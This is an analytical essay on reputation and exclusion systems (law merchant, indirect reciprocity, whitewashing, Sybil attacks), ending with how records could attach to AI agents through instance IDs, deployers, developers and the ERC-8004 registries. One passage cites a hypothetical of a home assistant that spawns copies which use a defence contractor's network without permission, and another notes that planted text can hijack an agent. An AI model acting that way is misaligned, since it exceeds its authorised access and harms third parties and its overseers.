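Ali and Miller leave out the effort of reporting and the fear of retaliation, either of which could keep an honest buyer quiet. They also assume that sellers don't gain from one another's losses. A seller who wants a rival's customers can't be trusted to report on that rival, and news travels more slowly if only buyers pass it on.

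### A judge with a ledger

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) start from the problem that it is impractical for traders in a large community to be perfectly informed about one another. They argue that the law merchant, a system in which private judges applied commercial law in medieval Europe, solved this problem with much less information. In their model, a trader needs to ask only about the person she is about to deal with, and each transaction has five steps.

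1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two then deal, and each performs or cheats.
3. A victim may pay a further fee to complain, but only if she made the enquiry beforehand.
4. The judge decides whether the complaint is valid and, if it is, orders the cheat to compensate her.
5. The cheat pays, or the judge enters the unpaid judgment in the record.

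Milgrom and colleagues stress that the system has to persuade merchants to do several things that may cost them something, including gathering information, giving evidence and paying what they owe. Suppose that an enquiry costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.2 and the judge awards 1.5. Let g be 1 and δ be 0.9, with a dealing in every round. The reasons for each step are easiest to see by starting with the last step and working backwards.

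A trader who refuses to pay a judgment loses all his later dealings. Each is worth 0.9 to him after the enquiry fee, and together they are worth 8.1 today, so he would rather pay the 1.5. A victim can therefore expect to receive the money, which makes it worth spending 0.2 to complain. A trader considering cheating can foresee that his partner would complain and that he would gain 1 but pay 1.5, so he keeps the agreement. His partner pays for the enquiry because without it she couldn't complain, and he could then cheat her without penalty.

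Even if she didn't care what others thought of her, she would have a reason to join the boycott of a trader with an unpaid judgment. He has already lost his good standing, so he would have no reason to pay a second judgment and would probably cheat her.

The compensation must be at least as large as the gain from cheating, but no larger than the value of the cheat's future dealings. With an enquiry fee of 0.1 and g at 1, both conditions can be met if δ is at least 0.53. The threshold would be 0.50 if everybody learned of every breach for free, so the fee weakens reputation only slightly. The system also avoids the difficulty with common knowledge. If both traders hear the judge's answer, it is common knowledge between them, and nobody else has to know why one of them refused.

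Bob also no longer has a reason to stay silent. The judge awards him a payment from Ann for complaining, and once she has paid, she is in good standing again and he can still trade with her. Ali and Miller show that under permanent exclusion, a reward from an innocent partner generally can't solve the problem, because the victim and that partner must still be able to trust each other with it.

The judge needs hardly any coercive power. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* gives the example of Antonio, who sells Bassanio inferior goods and leaves town, beyond the reach of any official. In the model, nobody has to pursue him, because if he wants to trade at the fair again, his next partner will learn that he owes Bassanio money. Like any threat of exclusion, this one fails if future trade at the fair is worth too little to him. Medieval fairs may not have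 worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there.

The judge has to be fairly accurate. If he wrongly dismisses more than a third of valid complaints, a cheat expects to pay less than 1, and cheating becomes profitable. If he wrongly upholds more than about 13 per cent of false complaints, paying 0.2 to accuse an honest partner becomes worthwhile. Vanderschraaf cites a proof by Hill that cooperation in the model survives if the judge's error rate is low enough. One reason is that an honest trader who loses a case can pay 1.5 and go on trading, whereas a false public report would exclude him for ever under the basic Humean strategy.

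A corrupt judge is more dangerous than a careless one. A cheat will buy an acquittal if it costs less than his profit from cheating. The judge can also threaten an honest trader with a false entry in the record, and the trader would pay almost 8.1, the value of his good standing, to prevent it. The judge may hold back for fear of losing future fees, since merchants can stop consulting him or go to another fair, but only if they learn from someone else that he takes bribes.

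## What should a record contain, and how long should exclusion last?

In the law merchant model, the judge's ledger lists only unpaid judgments, so a trader who turns away a debtor keeps a clean record. Many records are cruder. Suppose a district keeps a book that shows only whether each farmer helped when a neighbour needed it. Last year the early farmer left his neighbour's corn standing, so this year Carol refuses to help him. The book now has the same entry for both, and a newcomer who reads it has no reason to trust Carol more than the man she refused.

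The book is a first-order record, which shows what agents did but nothing about the people they did it to. A second-order record also shows whether those people were in good standing, so it would let the newcomer see that Carol's refusal was justified. Online platforms have used both kinds. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) note that eBay's users had no information about how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, while Airbnb's users could read the feedback a partner had left about the people he dealt with.

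A first-order record does little harm in the Covenant Game, where refusing and cheating are different acts. Clark and colleagues show that first-order records can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a similar exit option, as long as people live long and errors are rare. These records cause problems with harvest help, gifts and other favours, because refusing a favour is the same act as cheating.

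### Four rules for judging an act

Much of the research on this problem uses a simpler game. A donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or refuse. Onlookers then label the donor good or bad, and later donors use the label to decide whether to help that donor. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, because people treat an agent according to how it has treated others. The table shows how onlookers label the donor under four common rules, as defined in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023).

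| Rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Image scoring ignores the partner's standing, so it needs only a first-order record. Under this rule, Carol has to help the cheat to keep her good name. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problem as the scoring dilemma. People who refuse to help cheats lose their good names and do worse than people who help everyone. Once indiscriminate helpers are common, people who help nobody can exploit them.

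The rule called shunning has a confusing name, because a donor who meets a bad partner becomes bad whether she helps him or shuns him. Under simple standing she stays good either way, and under stern judging she stays good only by refusing to help.

When everyone agrees on each agent's reputation, stern judging usually does best. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated populations of 100 with b five times as large as c and a 1 per cent rate for each kind of error. On their index of average cooperation, stern judging scored about 0.96, simple standing 0.75, image scoring 0.51 and shunning 0.24.

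In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own rule for judging donors. After a conflict between tribes, the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. The rules could take the donor's earlier standing into account, but the tribes converged on stern judging, which ignores it. Pacheco and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity, since there is always one good move and making it once restores a person's standing. They also cite research on online trade in which publishing a seller's detailed feedback history did no more for cooperation than publishing only the latest rating.

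One drawback of restoring standing so quickly is that a person in bad standing can clear his name by refusing to help somebody else in bad standing, as *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) notes. The early farmer could regain good standing by staying at home a second time, if the neighbour he let down was also a cheat. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes a rule called Staying, under which onlookers leave the donor's standing unchanged whenever the recipient is in bad standing. The Humean strategy treats refusals in the same way, since boycotting a guilty party does not change the boycotter's own standing.

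### What simple records can achieve

A reader may have to trace a long chain of earlier refusals to know whether Carol's refusal was justified. Clark and colleagues (2021) avoid this by recording what both parties did in each dealing. People in good standing cooperate with one another, and both sides defect whenever either is in bad standing. A person who defects alone loses good standing, but mutual defection counts against nobody. With such a record, cooperation is possible in any prisoner's dilemma if people live long and errors are rare.

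A record of only an agent's own acts can support less cooperation, because each defection reduces his later trade by the same amount, whoever his partner was. He will perform with an honest partner only if that loss is greater than g, his gain from cheating her. He will refuse to perform with a cheat only if that loss is smaller than l, the amount he saves by refusing. Both conditions can hold only if g is less than l. Clark and colleagues prove that otherwise everyone always defects in the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which anyone who deviated alone would be worse off.

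*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) calculates how much cooperation a simple record can support when g is less than l. In its model, members of a very large population meet in random pairs. Each person has a fixed chance of surviving to the next round, and newcomers with clean records replace those who leave. A record contains only a count of defections, and a small share of cooperative acts is mistakenly recorded as defection. Two people cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections and otherwise both defect, so anyone who reaches K is excluded from cooperation for life.

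K, the number of marks that leads to exclusion, cannot be too low, because even people who always try to cooperate collect marks, some by mistake and one each time they refuse an outcast. In one example, people live for five rounds on average and 2 per cent of cooperative acts are recorded wrongly. If a single mark is enough for exclusion, only 25 per cent of the population are in good standing in the long run. If exclusion takes two marks, the share is 99 per cent when everyone starts with a clean record, but 65 per cent when everyone starts as an outcast. K cannot be too high either, because a newcomer could then cheat freely until he came near the limit.

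When lives are long and errors are rare, some K works if g is less than l/(1 + l), but the share of people in good standing can then be at most l/(1 + l). The cap arises because a person one mark short of exclusion may meet an outcast. He becomes an outcast too if he refuses to cooperate, whereas cooperating loses him l but keeps his place. Suppose l is 2 and nine people in ten are in good standing. He can expect nine good dealings before he next meets an outcast, so he would rather accept the loss of 2 and cooperate, which undermines the outcast's exclusion. He will refuse only if at most two-thirds of the population are in good standing.

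When l is 2, at least a third of the population must be outcasts at any time, even though everybody follows the rule. Since l/(1 + l) is always below 1, the strategy cannot protect any agreement in which cheating doubles an agent's payoff. The 2021 paper shows that more complicated strategies can bring cooperation close to 100 per cent if l exceeds g by enough, or if g is small and l exceeds it by any amount. When g is not small, some people must at times cooperate even with partners who will cheat them, so that fewer people end up with hopeless records.

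In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) assume that an agent sees only a random sample of k of her partner's past acts before each dealing. Agents are infinitely patient, and a tiny share of the population follows fixed habits whether or not doing so benefits them. These few people make a bad record informative, since someone seen defecting is more likely to defect again.

Cooperation survives if agents see at least two of a partner's past acts (k ≥ 2) and gain less by defecting on a cooperator (g) than on a defector (l). They cooperate with a partner whose sample is clean, defect on one with two or more defections, and sometimes defect on one with a single defection. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, with k at 2, a sixth of ordinary agents defect after seeing one defection and the rest wait for two. If agents see only one act, g must also be no more than 1. If g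 is greater than l, defecting is most tempting against a partner who is likely to cooperate. Agents would then defect on people with clean records and spare those with bad ones, so a habitual defector would do better than anyone who cooperates.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, if outsiders can see that a dealing ended in a dispute but not who caused it, cooperation requires g to be less than (l + 1)/2. Above that level, deterring cheating would require more than half of an agent's later partners to defect after seeing a dispute. But each dispute also appears on the victim's record, so one defection would lead to more than one further defection on average, and cooperation would collapse. Showing what both parties did does not relax the condition. The best record in the model shows only how an agent treated partners who cooperated. It leaves out Carol's refusal of the cheat, so the refusal cannot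 hurt her, and it supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma.

The table collects these conditions and applies them to the numbers from Vanderschraaf's simulations.

| What a partner can see | Payoffs for which cooperation survives | With g = 1 and l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A count of defections, with exclusion at K marks (Clark and colleagues, 2019) | g < l/(1 + l) | No |
| Two or more past acts (Heller and Mohlin) | g < l | Yes |
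| Two or more past dealings, showing disputes or both parties' acts (Heller and Mohlin) | g < (l + 1)/2 | Yes |
| Past acts towards partners who cooperated (Heller and Mohlin) | Any | Yes |
| A full record of both parties' acts (Clark and colleagues, 2021) | Any | Yes |

The two results on seeing both parties' acts differ partly because the models give partners different information. In Clark and colleagues' model, partners see each other's whole records, so each knows what the other expects. In Heller and Mohlin's, each partner privately sees a sample of the other's past acts, and neither knows which acts the other has seen.

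### When onlookers disagree

Simple standing, shunning and stern judging all require onlookers to agree about the recipient's reputation. If onlookers disagree about Ann and Bob refuses to cooperate with her, stern judging makes them disagree about Bob too, and then about whoever meets Bob. Slow gossip set innocent people against one another in a similar way under the Humean strategy.

*Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) models a population in which people form their own opinions and sometimes err. Under stern judging, the chance that one person thinks well of another settles at one-half whatever the error rates are, so a good reputation carries no information. In simulations by Pires and colleagues, a rule close to stern judging produced the most cooperation when opinions were public and almost none when they were private. A rule close to image scoring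 produced a moderate amount in both cases. The ranking of the four rules therefore depends on whether opinions are public or private, and image scoring, the simple record that looked inferior, is more robust in a community without a public source of news.

People may be better off sharing a crude opinion than holding accurate ones that differ. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, compared judging people individually with judging a whole group by one randomly chosen member. Populations that relied on stereotypes cooperated more if the stereotypes circulated more widely than the individual reputations. But stereotyping is unfair to honest members of a group with a bad name, and in the same study it could leave a population open to invasion by defectors. A public body that announces its judgments is a better way to get people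 to agree. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, such a body can support at least as much cooperation as stern judging does, under any of the four rules, if it has the right size and strictness and everyone accepts its verdicts.

People without such an institution can look at more than one act before they judge someone. Michel-Mata and colleagues studied a rule they call "look twice, forgive once", in which observers look at two of a person's acts and consider the person good if at least one was good. Suppose observers misread one act in fifty. If they look once, they condemn 2 per cent of people who always help. If they look twice and require both acts to be good, they condemn 4 per cent, but if they forgive one bad act, they condemn only 0.04 per cent. However, forgiving one bad act also lets a person who never helps pass as good 4 per cent of the time,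 compared with 2 per cent when observers look once.

In the simulations, the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, and errors of action and of judgment each occurred 2 per cent of the time. With private opinions and stern judging, observers who looked once lost out to people who never help. Observers who looked twice and forgave once could sustain cooperation in more than 99.8 per cent of dealings, under both stern judging and image scoring. Observers who looked twice and forgave nothing did even worse than those who looked once. However, looking twice and forgiving once may not be enough to start cooperation. Under stern judging, a few forgiving observers could not establish themselves among people who never help, because they gave too many of those people the benefit of the doubt.

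More forgiveness worked better when errors were more common or helping required less sacrifice. Even when information was free, observers did not generally come to use all of it. Those who looked at more acts judged others good more readily, so people who looked at fewer could sometimes refuse to help these lenient observers without losing their good opinion.

### Accidental breaches

Even when everyone agrees about what happened, some failures are accidents, as when a farmer sets out to help his neighbour and his cart breaks an axle. Like the mistakes that Vanderschraaf considers, accidents would eventually make everyone an outcast if exclusion were permanent. If 1 per cent of dealings failed by accident, only about 37 per cent of agents would remain in good standing after 100 dealings.

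Allowing a few failures before exclusion only delays the exclusion of agents that fail by accident. If agents are excluded after their third accident, 92 per cent are still in good standing after 100 dealings, but only 42 per cent after 300. An agent that knows it can fail twice without being excluded may also breach commitments deliberately.

Ending exclusion after a fixed time solves the problem, provided that the penalty still deters. Suppose an outcast earns nothing, and exclusion lasts for T rounds. The farmer from the earlier calculation does at least as well by keeping his promise if

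q·x·(δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ g.

If δ = 0.9 and g, q and x are all 1, an agent who cheats loses 0.9 from one round of exclusion, which is less than he gains by cheating. Two rounds deter him because he loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If 1 per cent of dealings fail by accident, an honest agent goes 100 rounds on average between accidents and then sits out two, so about 2 per cent of agents are excluded at any time. Accidents make an honest agent's future slightly less secure, which reduces the loss from cheating to about 1.66, but this is still enough to deter it. If only half of breaches become known, the average loss from two rounds is 0.86, which is too little, so exclusion must last three rounds, which raises the average loss to 1.22.

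Clark and colleagues use exclusion of this kind in one of their 2021 proofs. An offender returns to good standing only after M rounds in which he and his partner both defect. They show that M can be large enough to deter cheating and still small enough to keep most people in good standing, again if lives are long and errors are rare.

A community could instead forgive some breaches at random. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* derives a rule under which onlookers excuse a refusal with probability 1 − c/b. If b is five times c, they excuse four refusals in five. A donor who refuses saves c, but with probability c/b he loses one later favour worth b. His expected loss is therefore also c, so he does equally well by helping or refusing, and any more forgiveness would make refusing the better choice. Forgiving at random has the same effect on deterrence as a lower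 q. The random draw must also be public, because people who each decided privately whom to forgive would soon disagree about who was in good standing.

### What longer exclusion buys

The table below shows how the length of exclusion affects deterrence and accidental losses when δ is 0.9, there is a dealing in every round and every breach is known. The last column assumes that 1 per cent of dealings fail by accident.

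| Rounds of exclusion | Largest gain from a breach that it deters | Share of honest agents excluded at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 2% |
| 5 | 3.69 | 5% |
| 10 | 5.86 | 9% |
| 20 | 7.91 | 17% |
| 50 | 8.95 | 33% |
| Permanent | 9.00 | Rises towards 100% |

Longer exclusion deters larger breaches, but each further round adds less because the offender discounts it more heavily. Going from 20 rounds to 50 raises the largest deterrable gain by about an eighth but doubles the number of honest agents who are excluded. Their would-be partners also lose the chance to deal with them. Long exclusion gives offenders more reason to return under a new name, while the prospect of an offender's return can give victims a reason to report a breach, as in Ali and Miller's model. When agents are impatient, there is less room to shorten exclusion. With δ at 0.5, an agent loses only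 1 from permanent exclusion, so no shorter term will deter a breach that gains him 1.

Longer exclusion also protects people from agents who are unreliable by disposition. In the district described earlier, where a minority of farmers are unreliable, a farmer with one known breach has a 63 per cent chance of keeping his next promise, which is too low for a partner who stands to lose 2. Sitting out two rounds does not change that estimate, because it provides no new evidence of which kind of farmer he is. A partner who cares only about her own safety will still refuse him when his term ends.

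New conduct is more informative than the passage of time. If the farmer keeps one small promise after his breach, his chance rises to 69 per cent, above the two-thirds she requires. After two breaches and no kept promises it is 52 per cent, and he would have to keep five promises in a row to get back above two-thirds. This is a reason to treat a second breach much more severely than a first, and to let offenders return through dealings in which their partners risk little. The record therefore has to show both the breach and what the agent did after it.

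Joshua Plotkin, who worked with Michel-Mata on private reputations, told Templeton Ideas that people who forgive endlessly end up thinking everyone is good, and that defectors can exploit them. He also acknowledged that the work does not yet account for some offences being much worse than others. In the formula for T, a breach that gains the agent 1 requires two rounds of exclusion, and one that gains 5 requires eight. Lenders seem to make a similar distinction, since Cruces and Trebesch found that states stayed out of credit markets for longer when their creditors had lost more. Other partners can make this distinction only if the record shows how large each breach was.

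## Can a defector shed its record?

An agent can escape exclusion through whitewashing, which means returning under a new identity that doesn't carry its bad record. Unlike Vanderschraaf's Invisible Foole, a whitewasher doesn't need to hide its breach. Everyone may know what happened and which name to avoid, as long as nobody connects that name with the new one.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told false stories about herself in an online support group for people with eating disorders. The members found her out and drove her away. She moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also banished her, and then to another, where she said she was dying of AIDS. After a similar deception in a group for parents of premature babies, members agreed to give a coordinator proof that they were parents. Many stopped posting, and the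 suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

### What a new name has to cost

Let f be the total loss an agent bears when it starts under a new name, whether in money, delay or bad treatment. An agent that cheats today gains g, then returns in the next round under a new name and bears f. With a discount factor of δ, this deters cheating only if δf ≥ g. If δ is 0.9 and g is 1, f must be at least 1.11. An honest newcomer also bears f but earns only 1 from its first dealing, so anyone who wants to trade only once will stay away. If only half of breaches become known, a cheat needs a new name half as often, and f must be at least 2.22.

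Longer exclusion doesn't help, because an offender will pay f whenever that is cheaper than waiting. When δ is 0.9 and people can't change their names, permanent exclusion deters any breach that gains up to 9. If they can change their names, f would have to be 10 to deter the same breaches. f would then equal everything an honest newcomer can expect to earn, including from its first dealing, so it would have no reason to join.

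If a defector can change names for free, the deterrent has to come from how people treat strangers. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players from a large population are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with g and l both equal to 1. In each round, a fixed share of the players leave and the same number of new players arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

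If names were fixed, people could cooperate with newcomers and defect for one round against anyone who had just broken the rules. When people can freely change their names, an offender can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. It also fails to have everyone defect after any breach, whether permanently or for a time, because in a large population someone breaks the rules by mistake in almost every round.

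The players can still sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that veterans sometimes cheat them and they have to cooperate anyway. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, a veteran must cheat a newcomer about 58 per cent of the time. A newcomer's expected payoff is then −0.05 in its first round, and a veteran's is 1.06. The difference of 1.11 equals the entry cost calculated above, because a player's nine-tenths chance of staying for another round takes the place of δ in the calculation. The average payoff across the population falls from 1 to 0.95.

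Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better if the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must expect more than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that difference is for veterans to cheat newcomers. Compared with cooperation, the newcomer then loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, for a joint loss of 1. If the two didn't deal at all, each would lose 1, so the joint loss would be larger and the newcomer's penalty smaller. Some mistreatment of honest strangers is therefore unavoidable in this model as long as people can change their names freely.

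### Fees, deposits, small stakes and single identities

An entry fee can replace this mistreatment. It wastes nothing if the other participants receive the money, but it affects rich and poor differently. Suppose a lifetime of honest dealing is worth 10 to everyone, and a rich participant minds losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. The fee must be at least 111 to stop the rich from cheating and paying again, but the poor would pay at most 10 to join. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best fee will often shut some people out and still fail to deter the wealthiest.

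A deposit is easier on honest newcomers, who have to raise the money but get it back when they leave, losing only its use in the meantime. Somebody has to hold the deposit and decide who has broken a commitment, which brings back the problem of careless and corrupt judges. Because a third party takes the cheat's money, a deposit is closer to enforcement than to exclusion.

People can also limit newcomers to small dealings. Suppose payoffs shrink in proportion to the size of a dealing, again with δ at 0.9 and g at 1. If a newcomer's first two dealings are two-fifths of the normal size, it gives up 1.14, which is enough to stop an established agent from cheating and starting again under a new name. With three dealings of half the normal size, an honest newcomer would give up more, about 1.36, but the limit would not deter cheating. A cheat would get half of 2 from its first dealing under each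 new name, so it would earn 1 per round, as much as an honest agent in good standing. The first dealings must therefore be small enough that cheating in them repeatedly earns less than honest dealing. Small dealings are also more wasteful than a fee, because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up.

The remaining remedy is to give each person only one name. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that issues each person a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given community, such as a set of support groups. Others refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks an identifier, so people choose to get one. Honest newcomers then owe no dues.

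The identifier need not reveal its owner. In the paper's analogy, an applicant types her chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She now has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Encryption can do the same electronically. She should wait before using the pseudonym, because the intermediary might otherwise connect it with its latest applicant. The scheme works only if the intermediary can tell people apart. It also leaves an honest person no way to escape a mistaken entry, so the community needs some rule for forgiving mistakes.

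### False praise and second-hand names

A defector with many names can use them to recommend one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. This is more dangerous than simple whitewashing because the defector returns with a good record instead of a blank one and avoids the dues imposed on newcomers. Counting recommendations does not prevent the attack if the defector can freely create recommenders.

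One defence is to limit how much trust can reach the whole group of false names. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for payments between AI agents, does this by having each honest agent limit what it will risk on those it trusts. If honest agents will risk 5 in total on a cheat and its false names, that total stays at 5 even if the cheat creates a thousand more names that vouch for one another without limit. The cheat can still take the 5, and the scheme also holds back an honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet.

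A defector can also buy a good name from an agent that is about to retire. A retiring agent would accept almost any price, so if many are leaving, a good name may sell for less than the 1.11 needed to deter cheating. But in work by Steven Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick cite, the possibility of selling a name privately also gives a retiring agent a reason to stay honest to the end. This could help when traders know which round is the last, since a trader with no more deals ahead would still have a name to sell. In another of Tadelis's models, more skilled sellers sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless.

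### Erasing only the bad entries

A restaurant with a bad review can keep its name and pay the reviewer to take the review down. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies agents that can erase entries from their own records. After each dealing, an agent sees its new entry and decides whether to keep it. Partners see only the remaining entries and don't know how many dealings the agent has had or when. In the basic model, agents can't invent good entries.

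Pei proves that very long-lived agents almost never cooperate, even though cooperating can earn them good entries. An agent can always keep its present standing by cheating and then erasing the result, so it will cooperate only if a good entry would improve its prospects enough to make up for what it gives up by not cheating. Its prospects can improve only so far, so it can cooperate only a limited number of times before cheating for the rest of its life.

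Suppose g is 1, l is 2, and agents value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of one today, ignoring the chance that they will not be there to receive it. Pei's bound is then about 36 cooperative acts in a lifetime. If agents live for 1,000 rounds on average, they cooperate less than 4 per cent of the time. Longer lives make cooperation easier in most repeated games because agents have more to lose, but here they mean that more of the population have records that are already as good as they need to be.

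Some cooperation can survive if agents are patient, g is greater than l, and lives are neither too short nor too long. In Pei's example, seniors, who have at least one cooperative act on record, cheat everyone. Juniors cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with one another, to become seniors. This isn't worthwhile if lives are so short that juniors don't expect to enjoy being seniors, or so long that there are too many seniors and too few juniors to exploit.

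The condition on g and l is the reverse of the one that Clark and colleagues and Heller and Mohlin found for simple records that nobody can edit. Pei shows that when agents have simple records and g is no greater than l, cooperation disappears from every equilibrium that is robust to small private differences in payoffs. Even when g is greater than l, cooperation can never become close to universal.

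Dating the entries in a record would make it harder to hide defections by erasing them. If a platform shows only the average rating from the last six months, a restaurant that erases every new review will have no rating after six months, and customers can treat the gap as a bad sign. Showing the latest ten reviews, however old, does not work, because the restaurant can keep ten good ones on display indefinitely by erasing every later review.

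### Which AI system broke the promise?

A farmer's record belongs to one person, but it is less clear what an AI agent's record should be attached to. An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks such as buying goods or sending messages. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies, some of which shut down when the job is done. Three months later, investigators find that something in this group used a defence contractor's network without permission. The culprit might be one agent, all eighteen, or some combination that no longer exists.

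A record of broken commitments could be attached to an AI system at several levels. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from the instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, which stays the same until someone retrains it, from the agent, which is the model together with its instructions, tools and credentials. The record could also be attached to the deployer, the company that runs the system for users, or to the developer that trained the model.

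| Record attached to | What a breach is evidence about | How to shed the record | Who loses if others refuse to deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | One session or task | Start another session | The user, briefly |
| Configured agent | Copies with the same instructions and tools | Change the instructions and register again | The deployer |
| Model version | Every agent built on that model | Retrain it or switch to another | The developer and its customers |
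| Deployer | All the agents it runs | Found a new company | The deployer |
| Developer | All its models | Found a new company, at far greater expense | The developer and its customers |

Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so the conduct of one copy is evidence about the others. Suppose models vary in reliability as the farmers in the earlier example did. After one copy breaks a promise, the chance that an identical copy will keep its next promise falls from 86 to 63 per cent, the same as for the copy that broke it. Now suppose the next copy has different instructions, and there is an even chance that its reliability depends only on them, which would make the earlier breach irrelevant. The chance that this copy will keep its promise is then 74 per cent. A partner who needs a two-thirds chance should refuse the identical copy and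 accept the one with new instructions.

A deployer could exploit this by changing a few words of the instructions and claiming a fresh start, so partners need to know how much has changed. A perfect record of answering questions is weak evidence of how an agent will behave once it has new tools, such as access to a bank account. Retraining may remove a fault or introduce one. An outsider can also change the instructions without the deployer's knowledge, by planting text that the agent then follows. A breach caused this way is closer to an accident, though it shows that the agent is easy to hijack.

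A record of good conduct also carries over between copies. Partners already know something about a new copy of a well-known model, so it need not prove itself as much as a newcomer would. But they have to be sure which model they are dealing with. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, provides no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed system is that model.

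### Who bears the loss?

Exclusion may not deter at the level where partners have the best evidence. Refusing to deal with an instance protects the refuser, but an instance that will end within the hour has almost no future dealings to lose, and its user can open another. Exclusion deters only if the loss falls on someone who can change how the agent behaves and who will still be there to bear it.

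If the record belongs to the model version, everyone who uses the model shares the loss. Suppose a hundred companies deploy the same model, and one of them instructs its agent to break a promise for a gain of 1. Others respond by cutting their dealings with all agents built on that model by 1 per cent. If each company's future dealings are worth 9, each loses 0.09. The company that broke the promise still gains 0.91 overall, while the other ninety-nine bear a loss they did not cause.

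If the record belongs to the deployer, the guilty company stands to lose the full 9. It chooses the instructions and tools, so it can usually prevent such a breach. If a model breaks promises despite good instructions, the company can't retrain it but can buy from another developer, which passes some of the loss on to the developer at fault. A record attached to the developer imposes that loss directly and is the hardest to shed, but it also penalises the developer for what customers do with its models, including customers it can't supervise because they run copies on their own machines. By default, the record therefore seems best attached to the deployer for breaches that come from instructions, and to the developer for faults that appear across many deployments.

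Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people responsible will not be enough once AI agents act for long periods with little supervision. They want the law to deter the agents directly, which requires entities with stable goals and something to lose. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI agents run. It would hold property and make contracts in its own name, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. Because agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, those running an A-corp would have a reason to protect its assets and to share control only with agents that have the same goals.

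An A-corp would give a record a durable owner with assets at stake. But the argument rests on a prediction that future AI agents will respond to the prospect of losing resources much as a rational firm would. Owners might also whitewash a bad record by closing one A-corp and opening another. Because the proposal requires identifiable human owners, partners could guard against this by checking the owner's record as well as the company's.

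### Identifiers and registries

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an identifier that links to other information, such as safety tests and past incidents. The incidents could concern that instance, its user, one version of the system or all versions, so a reader could consult whichever level matters. The proposal also has rules for common ways in which an identity might change:

- A saved session that a user reopens keeps its identifier.
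- If a session splits into two branches, each gets a new identifier with a link to the original.
- A system built from several instances gets its own identifier, which can link to its parts.
- A model that someone has trained further gets a new system identifier with a link to the old one.

These links would make it harder to shed a record by copying. If a user told an agent to run a telephone scam and it created other agents to make the calls, investigators could trace each caller back to the original agent. The links are easy to evade, though, because a user can paste the contents of an old session into a new one. Users might also lend their identifiers to others, and an attacker might use somebody else's identifier if the system can't verify who it belongs to.

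*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company. An intermediary could keep that identity private and reveal it only for legal action. Identity binding would be the closest equivalent to one name per person, because a deployer would keep the same identity however many agents it created. Practice is some way behind, with only 21.9 per cent of organisations treating AI agents as separate identities and 45.6 per cent running them on shared access keys, according to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues.

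The largest working experiment is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single body controls. It has been in use on Ethereum since January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, and a reputation registry stores feedback about the agent. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working registry for these checks on the three blockchains they studied. The owner can transfer the token or change the registration file linked to it, so a good reputation can pass to a different owner or a different agent.

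Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and feedback on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of filing one piece of feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
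| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
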